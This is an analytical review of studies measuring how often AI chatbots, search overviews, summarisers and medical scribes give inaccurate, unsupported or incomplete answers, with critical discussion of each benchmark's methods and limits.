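The EBU and the BBC ran one of the largest international tests of how AI products answer news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and were not meant to trip the assistants up. Journalists, 271 in all, graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. They counted a problem as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader or had a similarly serious effect.

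By this standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, a figure the press often quoted as if it were an error rate. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included answers with no direct link. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. The 20% is the closest to a rate of false answers, and it hardly varied between the four products (18–22%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Without it, the share of answers with any significant problem would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

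Answers to straightforward factual questions had the fewest problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% on the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had changed from day to day. Of the 1,053 answers that included a quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. Perplexity, for instance, attributed two statements about a strike by Birmingham refuse workers to sources that did not contain them.

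These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the graders' employers compete with these products for readers, although every broadcaster had a second team check that there was clear evidence for each significant problem. Second, each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people would write. The graders did not penalise answers that used other sources, but the request may have made assistants more likely to cite a broadcaster for something it had not published.

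Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the later round, despite a switch from paid to free versions of some products. Inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%, but the two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers, so this smaller change could be chance. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The products tested had changed a good deal by then. ChatGPT's free version, for example, had moved from GPT-4o to a form of GPT-5 by October 2025.

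*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a newer study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested whether chatbots' answers stay the same. Fact checkers asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, on topics such as asylum support. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied to all four nations.

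Dropping a condition in this way turns a true statement into a false one for some readers. The consumer group Which? found a similar case when ChatGPT said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area. The requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not need.

Chatbots did worse on false claims that were still spreading online. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked them about faked images and rumours concerning wars and the royal family. Several models repeated the misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. Chatbots were still more likely than search engines to challenge false claims in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The testers put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, including why Ukraine had bombed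 a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots may recognise widely debunked propaganda more easily than the small factual errors that Suzgun and colleagues planted.

### Legal and financial answers

Companies sell legal research tools that search a database of cases and statutes before answering. The best-known test of them, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), was a Stanford study that put over 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Depending on the product, 17% to 33% of answers contained a hallucination, defined as a false statement or a source that did not support the claim. Those products date from 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

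HalluHard took 200 of its 250 legal questions from that study. Its rates of 33–36% with search count claims instead of answers and are for general chatbots without a legal database, so they don't show that nothing has improved. They do suggest that searching the open web is a poor substitute for a legal database.

Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports on a test by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on topics such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, and ran each question five times. The models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Excluding those from one retired model, 43% of answers passed. Claude Opus 5 did best with 61%, but it passed only a third of the hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures.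 Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If answers need ten such items and each item has a 92% chance of being present and correct, only 43% of answers will pass. Most failures were omissions, with 37.1% incomplete in some general way and 18.4% missing a specific figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules were the main fault in 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all answers), and outdated rules in 2.3% (about 1.3% of all answers).

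For someone deciding about a pension, an answer that leaves out a deadline can cost as much as one that invents a rule, so the strict standard is defensible. But the headline that chatbots are wrong 57% of the time is misleading about the kinds of errors they make. Saturn also has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots fall short. Randall does not say whether the models could search the web, so some errors may come from answering from memory.

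### AI answers above search results

Google's AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The New York Times commissioned the most informative measurement of their accuracy from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check claims against sources.

Oumi entered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the more complex AI Overviews, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. It used GPT-5 to check whether each AI Overview contained the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the linked pages supported every claim. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share with at least one claim that the links didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of AI Overviews that were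 both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40% (Oumi's own figure for February is 39%). The links supported 67% of individual claims.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, those errors explain at most a third of the 9% of AI Overviews marked incorrect. Oumi adds that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on a smaller version that Google has corrected.

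The second objection is stronger, particularly against the most widely repeated number, the Times's report that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Taking 9% of 5 trillion searches a year gives about 51 million an hour, but only if every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Google often didn't show AI Overviews for news questions, which is why the EBU left them out of its study.

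Oumi acknowledges a weakness in how it measured support. Most links in AI Overviews lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi checked claims only against that passage, the page's title and its address. Claims supported only elsewhere on the page therefore counted as unsupported, so the true share of unsupported claims is probably below a third. Oumi used the same method in both rounds, so this weakness doesn't easily explain the increase between them, unless Google changed how it selects passages. Oumi also checked its judges by hand, but only on small samples, one of which had 25 AI Overviews.

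SimpleQA also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, because each question asks for a single fact. Health questions usually need more than one. *Does the Citation Matter?* cites an audit of AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy, which found that the vast majority lacked basic medical safeguards. Such an answer can be accurate, with links that support every sentence, and still omit when a parent should call a doctor.

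## Unsupported statements in summaries

A model that summarises an attached document doesn't have to search for the right page, so it avoids several of the errors found in web answers, but it can still make statements the document doesn't support. The best models now rarely do this with short news articles, but they do it more often with long and technical documents. When models summarise research, they also often state a result more broadly than the study did.

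### Why early models added so much

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues tested four summarising systems on 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset. Each system condensed every article into one sentence, and the study included the journalist's own one-sentence summary for comparison. Three annotators read all 2,500 pairs of article and summary and marked any words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word. Even under this strict rule, between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained something unsupported.

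Unsupported statements also appeared in 77% of the journalists' summaries. These summaries are the articles' introductory sentences, which XSum separates from the rest of the text. A journalist may give a date or a full name in the opening sentence and not repeat it, so the remaining text doesn't support it. The systems learned from about 204,000 such pairs. Training rewarded them for predicting the journalist's sentence word by word, including any details that appeared nowhere in the article. The systems couldn't work out these details from the article, but they could learn that summaries usually include them, so they supplied plausible names or dates of their own. Few of these additions were true because the systems mostly lacked the knowledge that the journalists presumably had.

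*FEQA* (2020) supports this explanation. It compared models trained on XSum with models trained on news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where the summaries stay close to the article's wording. The CNN and *Daily Mail* models were significantly more faithful, while two of the XSum models made errors in more than half of their sentences. XSum also requires much more rewording, which could cause errors by itself. But the XSum models more often added material, and the others more often contradicted the article, as one would expect if the additions came from the training examples.

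Loosely matched examples don't explain all the errors. In the BBC test, 17–20% of the systems' summaries garbled the article's own material, compared with 7% of the journalists'. Some of the journalists' errors were harmless. An article might mention Barack Obama and the office of president without saying that he held it, so "President Obama" could count as an error. The system that garbled the most can copy words from the article. It also added the least from outside, so copying prevented some additions but didn't stop the system from combining the copied words wrongly.

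Developers now train general-purpose models on far more varied text, and users can tell a chatbot to stick to the document. Extrinsic errors, where a summary adds information from outside the document, seem to have become mainly a weakness of small models. When Ravichander and colleagues examined errors in summaries from the better models in HALoGEN, 11 of the 17 extrinsic errors came from one small model, OLMo 7B. Wrong names, and wrong statements about the right person or thing, were still common.

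### How Vectara's leaderboard works

The best-known comparison of current models comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, along with tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara gives every model the same articles to summarise. Its own checker, a model called HHEM, compares each summary with the article and scores it from 0 to 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

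The threshold turns a graded score into a pass or fail. A summary that scores 0.49 fails and one that scores 0.51 passes, although the difference is tiny.

The prompt restricts the model to the passage, with no inference and no knowledge of its own. The summary must keep the passage's tone and be no longer than 20% of it. If the text is unreadable, irrelevant or too thin to summarise, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying that it can't summarise it. An earlier version also restricted models to the passage, but it had no length limit and no mention of inference.

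The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model refused to summarise, so a model could improve its result by refusing difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes an "answer rate", the share of articles that each model summarised. Its list of the top 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a model that refuses 5% of the articles and hallucinates on 10% of the rest has a published rate of 10%. If it would have hallucinated on every article it refused, its rate across all articles would be 14.5%.

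The first version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had a better safeguard against this. It used 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and calculated every rate from the 831 that all the models had summarised. By August 2025, though, it could no longer separate good models from very good ones. Twenty-five models had rates below 2%, so each had failed on fewer than 17 of the 831 documents. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then well out of date, had a rate of 1.9%, close to GPT-4's 1.8%.

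In late 2025, Vectara switched to 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. They cover law, medicine, finance, technology and other fields. At a rate of 10%, chance now accounts for less than one percentage point either way. Several models appear in both versions:

| Model | Old test, August 2025 | New test, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
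| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% or 7.7%, depending on version | Over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | Over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the new test, almost the same as its rate on the short articles. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had done slightly better on the short articles, but its rate at least quadrupled on the new test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new texts, because the prompt also changed, and its stricter wording may have helped some models more than others.

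These figures are a year old, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since, but they still show how much a model's rate depends on what it has to summarise. Someone who chose gpt-oss-120b for its 2.4% rate and then used it on technical manuals would have got far more unsupported statements than they expected.

### Length and complexity

Vectara sorted the new articles into 3,792 of low complexity and 3,939 of high complexity, and rates of unsupported statements were consistently higher for the complex ones. Its example of an easy text is a first-person account of panic attacks. Its difficult example, from a processor manual, explains what each group of pins does when the device starts. For example, pins 0 to 4 set the order in which the device tries different ways of starting, and pins 11 to 15 set the width of a data connection. A summary that swapped these two ranges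 would still read well, and only someone who checked the numbers would notice the error.

Error rates also tended to rise with article length when Vectara divided the articles into ten groups by size. Some of that increase comes from longer summaries, since each additional claim is another chance of an error. Under the 20% limit, a 600-word article allows a summary of 120 words, while a 24,000-word report allows 4,800. So a higher rate for long articles doesn't by itself mean that the model is more likely to get each claim wrong.

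*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that errors in summaries of long documents were disproportionately common towards the end of the summary, especially in longer summaries. The study covered four kinds of document and didn't compare models of different sizes, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for other documents or varies with model size. A reader with time to check only part of a long summary should probably start with the last part, where readers also tend to pay less attention.

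### Whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful

Many of the models above 10% on Vectara's new test are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final text. This may be because they add inferences. A model summarising the trial of drug X might first reason that nine patients out of 120 is a lot, and that older people tolerate the drug badly. This reasoning becomes part of the model's input as it writes the summary, so it can report its own conclusions as findings of the trial.

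*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models similarly often wrote steps that the document contradicted or didn't support when they answered questions about it. The problem was worse in the reasoning than in the final answers, so a correct answer could follow from unfaithful reasoning. This supports the first half of the explanation better than the second, because many of the unsupported steps evidently didn't make the answer wrong. But a summary has more room for stray conclusions than a short answer.

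Telling an ordinary model to reason first seems to make its summaries somewhat less faithful as well. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) had GPT-4.1 summarise documents from eight collections, using a plain prompt and several methods that add reasoning. AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, averaged 72.2 with the plain prompt and between 60.0 and 67.3 with four of the reasoning methods. SummaC, a similar measure, fell much less, from 34.1 to between 30.7 and 33.6.

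The larger drop is somewhat suspect. For two of the methods, most of it comes from the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, where AlignScore fell from 83.5 to 6.4 and 11.9. SummaC fell by only five points and two points on the same summaries, so the AlignScore drop looks more like a scoring problem than a sudden loss of faithfulness. On the other seven collections, these two methods lowered AlignScore by about three points and one point.

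The old version of the leaderboard has the most direct evidence, since Vectara tested several models with different amounts of reasoning, or alongside a close relative without it:

| Models compared | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal and high effort | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini, low and high effort | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking | 4.4% | 4.5% |
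| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental versions | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, original versions | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, versions from spring 2025 | 8.0% | 7.7% |

With 831 articles, one percentage point is about eight summaries, so the differences for Claude, Gemini and the later DeepSeek models could easily be due to chance. The two large differences were in opposite directions, as GPT-5 produced about 29 fewer faulty summaries with more reasoning, while the original R1 produced about 86 more than V3.

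Results for DeepSeek's models suggest that something in how they were trained mattered more than whether they reasoned, and that reasoning itself didn't cause the errors. The later version of R1 had about half the error rate of the earlier one, even though its summaries averaged 139 words instead of 77. Over roughly the same period, the rate doubled for V3, which isn't a reasoning model.

Other research also points to training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes a dispute over those that have been through every stage of later training. It cites work by Yao and colleagues in which imitating worked examples and then learning from rewards reduced hallucination, whereas using only one of the two methods tended to increase it. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on questions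 about things that don't exist, so it isn't a summarising test. Reasoning models did worse on it than others, but giving a model more room to reason didn't raise its rate. For the small open model gpt-oss-20b, the rate was lower at medium effort than at low effort. (At medium and high effort the model often ran out of space before finishing, which makes the comparison less clean.)

The ranking also depends on the test and the judge. FaithJudge, which judges a summary using labelled errors from other summaries of the same article, ranks models rather differently. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and the later R1 have rates of 6.7% and 9.8%, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, has a rate of 15.9%. On Vectara's old test, GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5% and the later R1 7.7%. The two leaderboards use different texts, so the judge is only one possible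 reason for the reversal. FaithJudge's most accurate version runs on a reasoning model, o3-mini, which might be more likely to accept another model's inferences. But o3-mini's own summaries, written at high effort, still had a rate of 12.5%.

On balance, reasoning doesn't reliably make summaries less faithful, at least for short texts. It might for long ones, where there is more material to draw conclusions from. Vectara's launch figures for the new test don't show whether it does, because they compare different models instead of the same model with and without reasoning.

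It is also debatable whether inferences should count as errors at all. Nine of the 120 patients in the drug X trial stopped because of dizziness, so a summary might give the figure as 7.5%. That number isn't in the source, but it follows from it. Maynez and colleagues explicitly excluded such inferences from their count, whereas Vectara's prompt forbids them. A model that does the division therefore breaks Vectara's instruction without writing an unsupported statement.

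Other inferences are less safe. "Drug X causes dizziness in some older people" goes beyond what the trial can establish, although it sounds like a rewording of the source. The source mentions no comparison group, and some people over 65 would have become dizzy during those 12 weeks anyway. Many doctors would still draw the same conclusion, and a patient may well be better off for reading it. A checker has to distinguish this sentence from the one with the percentage, and whether a score falls above or below 0.5 is a crude way to do it.

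At launch, Vectara didn't sort the flagged summaries into sound inferences, doubtful ones and plain mistakes. If a large share were sound, the rates would make the reasoning models look less reliable than they are. Someone would have to read a sample of them to find out. But a company that needs summaries containing only information from the source, for instance as evidence in a legal dispute, can reasonably take the rates as they are.

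### Scientific conclusions that become too broad

A summary can state a broader conclusion than its source supports. For example, "Drug X safely lowers blood pressure in adults" overgeneralises a result for people over 65. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to measure how often this happens. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases.

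These rates are many times higher than those of the same companies' models on Vectara's old test, where GPT-4o was at 1.5%, Llama 3.3 70B at 4.0% and DeepSeek V3 at 3.9%. The two tests used different texts, mostly news in Vectara's case, and measured different errors. Peters and Chin-Yee looked specifically at the scope of a conclusion, which a summary can get wrong without inventing a name, a number or an event. It may only drop "in this trial" or change "lowered" to "lowers". A general checker could easily accept such a summary, because nearly everything in it matches the source. A low rate on a leaderboard of news summaries is therefore weak evidence that a model will report the limits of a medical study.

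Newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, despite steady progress on other tests, so it is risky to assume that the problem has gone away since early 2025. One possible reason for the difference is that people prefer short, confident summaries and developers train models partly on people's preferences, but the study doesn't test this.

A broad statement in a summary can be correct. Other trials may have shown that drug X works in younger adults, for example. Researchers also often write "X reduces Y" when they mean that it did so in their sample, and a summary that copies such a sentence is faithful to it. A summary is misleading when the paper stated a limit and the model removed it, because readers of the summary can't tell that there was one. Shorter summaries are more likely to leave out limits, since qualifications take up space and the sentence still makes sense without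 them.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using a lower temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable words more often. They also recommend that developers test models specifically for this error. A reader can do a rough check by looking up who took part in the study and how long it lasted, then seeing whether the summary's main claim goes beyond those people or that period.

### Summaries of several documents

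A model summarising several documents can combine true details into a false claim. Suppose a second trial finds that drug X lowered blood pressure by 3 points in people aged 40 to 65. A summary of both trials might say that the drug "lowered blood pressure by 8 points in people over 40". The 8 comes from the first trial and the 40 from the second, but neither trial supports the sentence. A checker that compares the summary with one document at a time may find half of the claim in each.

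Claims about the documents as a group are even harder to verify. To check "most of the reports agree that costs rose", someone has to read every report, including those that don't mention costs.

*From Single to Multi* (2024) tested popular models of the time while varying the number of documents and what the summary should focus on. It counted up to 75% of the content they produced as hallucinated, but this overestimates how much had no basis in the documents. When the researchers examined more than 700 of the models' statements by hand, they found that many were faithful to the documents but too generic, or didn't follow the instructions. For example, a summary of customer reviews might accurately say that "customers value quality" when the prompt asked about delivery times.

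The same study also tested requests for summaries of subtopics that didn't appear in the documents. The right response is to say there is nothing to summarise, but every model wrote a plausible summary in more than 20% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 79%. Newer models probably do better, since GPT-4o was much more reliable than GPT-3.5 Turbo at declining in Hintsanen's test. However, Hintsanen told the models in the prompt to decline, whereas a manager who asks for a summary of "what the reports say about staff turnover" usually assumes that the reports cover it.

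The researchers tried simple ways of filtering the finished summaries, but these made the summaries worse in other respects. A filter can delete a doubtful statement but can't replace it with the correct information from the documents.

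## What summaries leave out, with the evidence from medical records

A filter that deletes every doubtful statement can make a summary completely faithful but useless. If the filter leaves only "A trial tested drug X in older adults", the source supports all of it, but a patient who reads it doesn't learn whether the drug worked or how it affected the people who took it.

Omissions are also harder to look for than a suspected invention, which a checker can test by searching the source for support for one sentence of the summary. To find omissions, the checker has to read the whole source and decide whether the reader would have wanted each fact. That work grows with the length of the source, while checking for inventions grows with the length of the summary.

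Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where a doctor can judge whether a missing fact would have changed the treatment. One patient in five arrives at the hospital with a record about as long as *Moby-Dick* (206,000 words), according to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025).

### Why models leave things out

The most obvious reason summaries leave things out is lack of space. In *CARE: A Conformal Safety Layer for Medical Summarization* (unrelated to the CARE method for combining judges), Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B summarise five kinds of medical text. GPT-5 then marked the source sentences that were important enough to keep but missing from the summary.

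| Source | Sentences in the source | Source length ÷ summary length | Source sentences marked important but missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 1.6 | 9.3% |
| Conversations between doctor and patient | 52 | 1.8 | 11.4% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 115 | 6.7 | 48.6% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 12.9 | 43.5% |
| Collected notes for a discharge summary | 359 | 10.0 | 61.0% |

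When the summary could be more than half as long as the source, about one sentence in ten was left out. When it had to be much shorter, four to six in ten were. The share of unsupported sentences varied far less, from 4.4% to 8.5%. The texts also differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of length. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a better-controlled method, in which a model writes shorter and shorter summaries of one text and researchers track which questions can still be answered from each version. The facts that disappear first are those the model prioritises least.

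Some omissions occur because the model receives only part of the record. UCLA is running a trial of a tool that summarises patients' charts for outpatient doctors. The trial's entry on the website Syfrah lists an input limit of 24,000 characters or 30 notes. The character limit is roughly 4,000 words, or 2% of a record as long as *Moby-Dick*. The tool uses recent notes unless the doctor selects others, so it can easily leave out an old but important note.

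The position of a fact in the source also matters. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) had models pick out the passages they would use for a summary, and recorded where each came from in the document. Every model without special training neglected the middle, although the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one of the collections. Training on documents with their parts shuffled could reduce the bias, but it also lowered the quality of the evidence and citations. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries are also less faithful to documents in the middle of the input.

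When a summary covers several documents, their order can affect whose views it includes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites work by Olabisi and Agrawal in which sorting tweets by dialect could make the summary favour whichever group came first. But some models favour the beginning of their input and others the end, according to the research reviewed in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), and one study it cites found that position had only a marginal effect in practical retrieval.

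Models are also bad at noticing missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code. When three of the models instead had to find lines added to poems, they all scored about 99.5%, compared with 30–74% for lines removed from poems.

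Fu and colleagues suspect that models have more trouble spotting deleted lines than added ones because of the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of its input as it writes. A deleted line leaves nothing to draw on. When the researchers put a visible marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per document.

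The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025, and later ones may well do better. The test also doesn't show that the weakness it measures is why summaries omit things, since a model writing a summary isn't comparing two copies. It is more relevant to the common remedy of asking a model to reread its summary and add whatever is missing. That is harder than the AbsenceBench task, because the summary rewords the source and most of the omissions are intentional.

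Finally, a model has to identify what is important. Journalists usually put the main news first, so a fact's position in a news article is a fair guide to its importance. A patient's record has fewer such signals, and a penicillin allergy might take up three words in a note about a sprained ankle. A prompt can make up for this by stating what the reader needs.

### Invented and omitted sentences in consultation notes

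Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested how much such prompts help. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 mock primary-care consultations, and produced 450 notes, nearly all written by GPT-4 from a transcript. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript for invented content, and every sentence of the transcript against the note for omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

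| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Share of errors rated major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, because omissions were much more common overall. A clinic that worked only on hallucinations would therefore leave more than three-quarters of the major errors in place. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients, because a much larger share of hallucinations than of omissions were major, but this is true only when comparing one error with another.

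Hallucinations and omissions also affected different parts of the note. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for patients and colleagues. Some of these contradicted what the doctor had said. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem and 35% their history, which includes medicines and allergies.

Changing the instructions had a large effect. Each row below covers 25 notes.

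| Instructions to the model | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, with a request to be very concise | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template, with detailed rules on what to include | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List the facts first, then write the note from the list | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fill in a structured form, first version | At most 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Structured form, with the detailed rules and fixed headings | 2 | 0 | 54 |

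The detailed rules still required concise notes, but they also required the model to include important negative findings (such as "no fever"), record whether the patient had drug allergies, keep quantities, and list each medicine with its dose. These are details a doctor looks for in a note. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 with the template and from 61 to none with the form.

Listing the facts first produced about twice as many major omissions as the plain template and six times as many major hallucinations. One likely reason for the omissions is that a fact left off the list can't appear in the note. The list also separates facts from their context in the conversation, which could explain some of the hallucinations.

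The best results are probably somewhat too favourable. Asgari and colleagues compared prompts on the same consultations, so the winning prompts may partly suit those particular conversations. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance, although the fall from 61 major omissions to none could not. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the original prompts. The study also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date. Stating what the reader needs probably still helps, but the rates are weak evidence about current models.

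### A summary tool inside hospital records

A consultation note covers one conversation, but a summary of a hospital record may have to draw on years of notes. In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool built into the records software of a health system with seven hospitals. They collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). On average, the tool had used 5.8% of the available notes.

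The 5.8% is the share of notes the tool used, not the share of important information it left out, though Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes what is apparently the same tool, under the name Inpatient Insights, as analysing recent patient data and highlighting important updates. A doctor starting a shift may not need most of a long record. Anything omitted from the other 94% of notes was left out before the writing began, so a better prompt or a more capable model couldn't have prevented it. Someone would have to read a sample of the unused notes to find out how often they contained something the doctor needed.

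The reported hallucination rate of 12% comes from an automated detector that split each summary into small units of content and checked each one. Bodanki and colleagues developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units. If it was wrong about 3% of these units, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 15%. The range could be wider, because five summaries are a small sample and may not resemble the rest.

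The 12% is a share of units, not of summaries. An average summary had about 60 units, so the detector flagged about seven per summary, which makes the tool look much worse than the headline does. But "hallucinates" may be too strong a word for some of the flagged units, which could include slightly wrong dates as well as invented diagnoses.

The tool was also inconsistent. Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair generated for the same patient, and only 37.9% of the pairs matched in meaning. Unless the patient's record had changed between the two summaries, the choice of what to include must have been partly arbitrary. A doctor who read one summary could miss a fact that another would have included.

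Almost all the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, but only 45.3% expected it to make their work more efficient and 46.1% used it often. Fewer than half (45.9%) were comfortable relying on a summary with little verification. That share seems high given seven flagged units per summary, although Yesil Science interprets it as a sign of distrust.

### Tools that listen to consultations

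AI scribes record a visit and draft the doctor's note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 of them for its doctors. Evaluators had tested each product on simulated visits. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* gives these results:

| Problem in at least one test | Products, out of 20 |
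|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health | 17 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content, such as referrals that never happened | 9 |

Six products missed mental-health issues in both tests. One invented finding was "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. A colleague reading it would assume the doctor had checked for lumps and might not check again.

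These figures are shares of products, not of notes. Each product was tested only twice, so a scribe that makes a serious mistake once in 50 visits would usually pass. If that mistake happened to occur during testing, the scribe would look as bad as one that fails every day. The test is good evidence that omissions were widespread among approved products, but it can't show which products were better. Sources also differ on how old the evidence is. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) dates the testing to before the products' approval in 2024, while the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) applies the findings to tools in use through summer 2025.

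In a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration, Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary-care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings (UW Medicine, 2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI notes scored lower in all five cases, by up to 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). They did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Raters would mark a note down for thoroughness if it left things out.

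According to NEJM Clinician, two of the recorded visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks. Some of the scribes' omissions may therefore come from speech recognition and not from summarising. This doesn't make the test unfair, because clinics have noise and masks too. The comparison did favour the clinicians, because they didn't write their notes under real-world constraints, a limitation mentioned in an account republished by Awesome Capital (2026), and doctors with patients waiting would probably write less.

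### How doctors' own summaries compare

Doctors omit things as well. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written consultation note. With their best prompts, the model made between two and three and a half omissions per note, and they describe the result as better than human. But when they had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, those notes had fewer omissions than the model's and slightly more hallucinations. This second comparison is more trustworthy because it uses one set of annotators and one definition of an error, and it doesn't support the claim that the model does better than humans on omissions.

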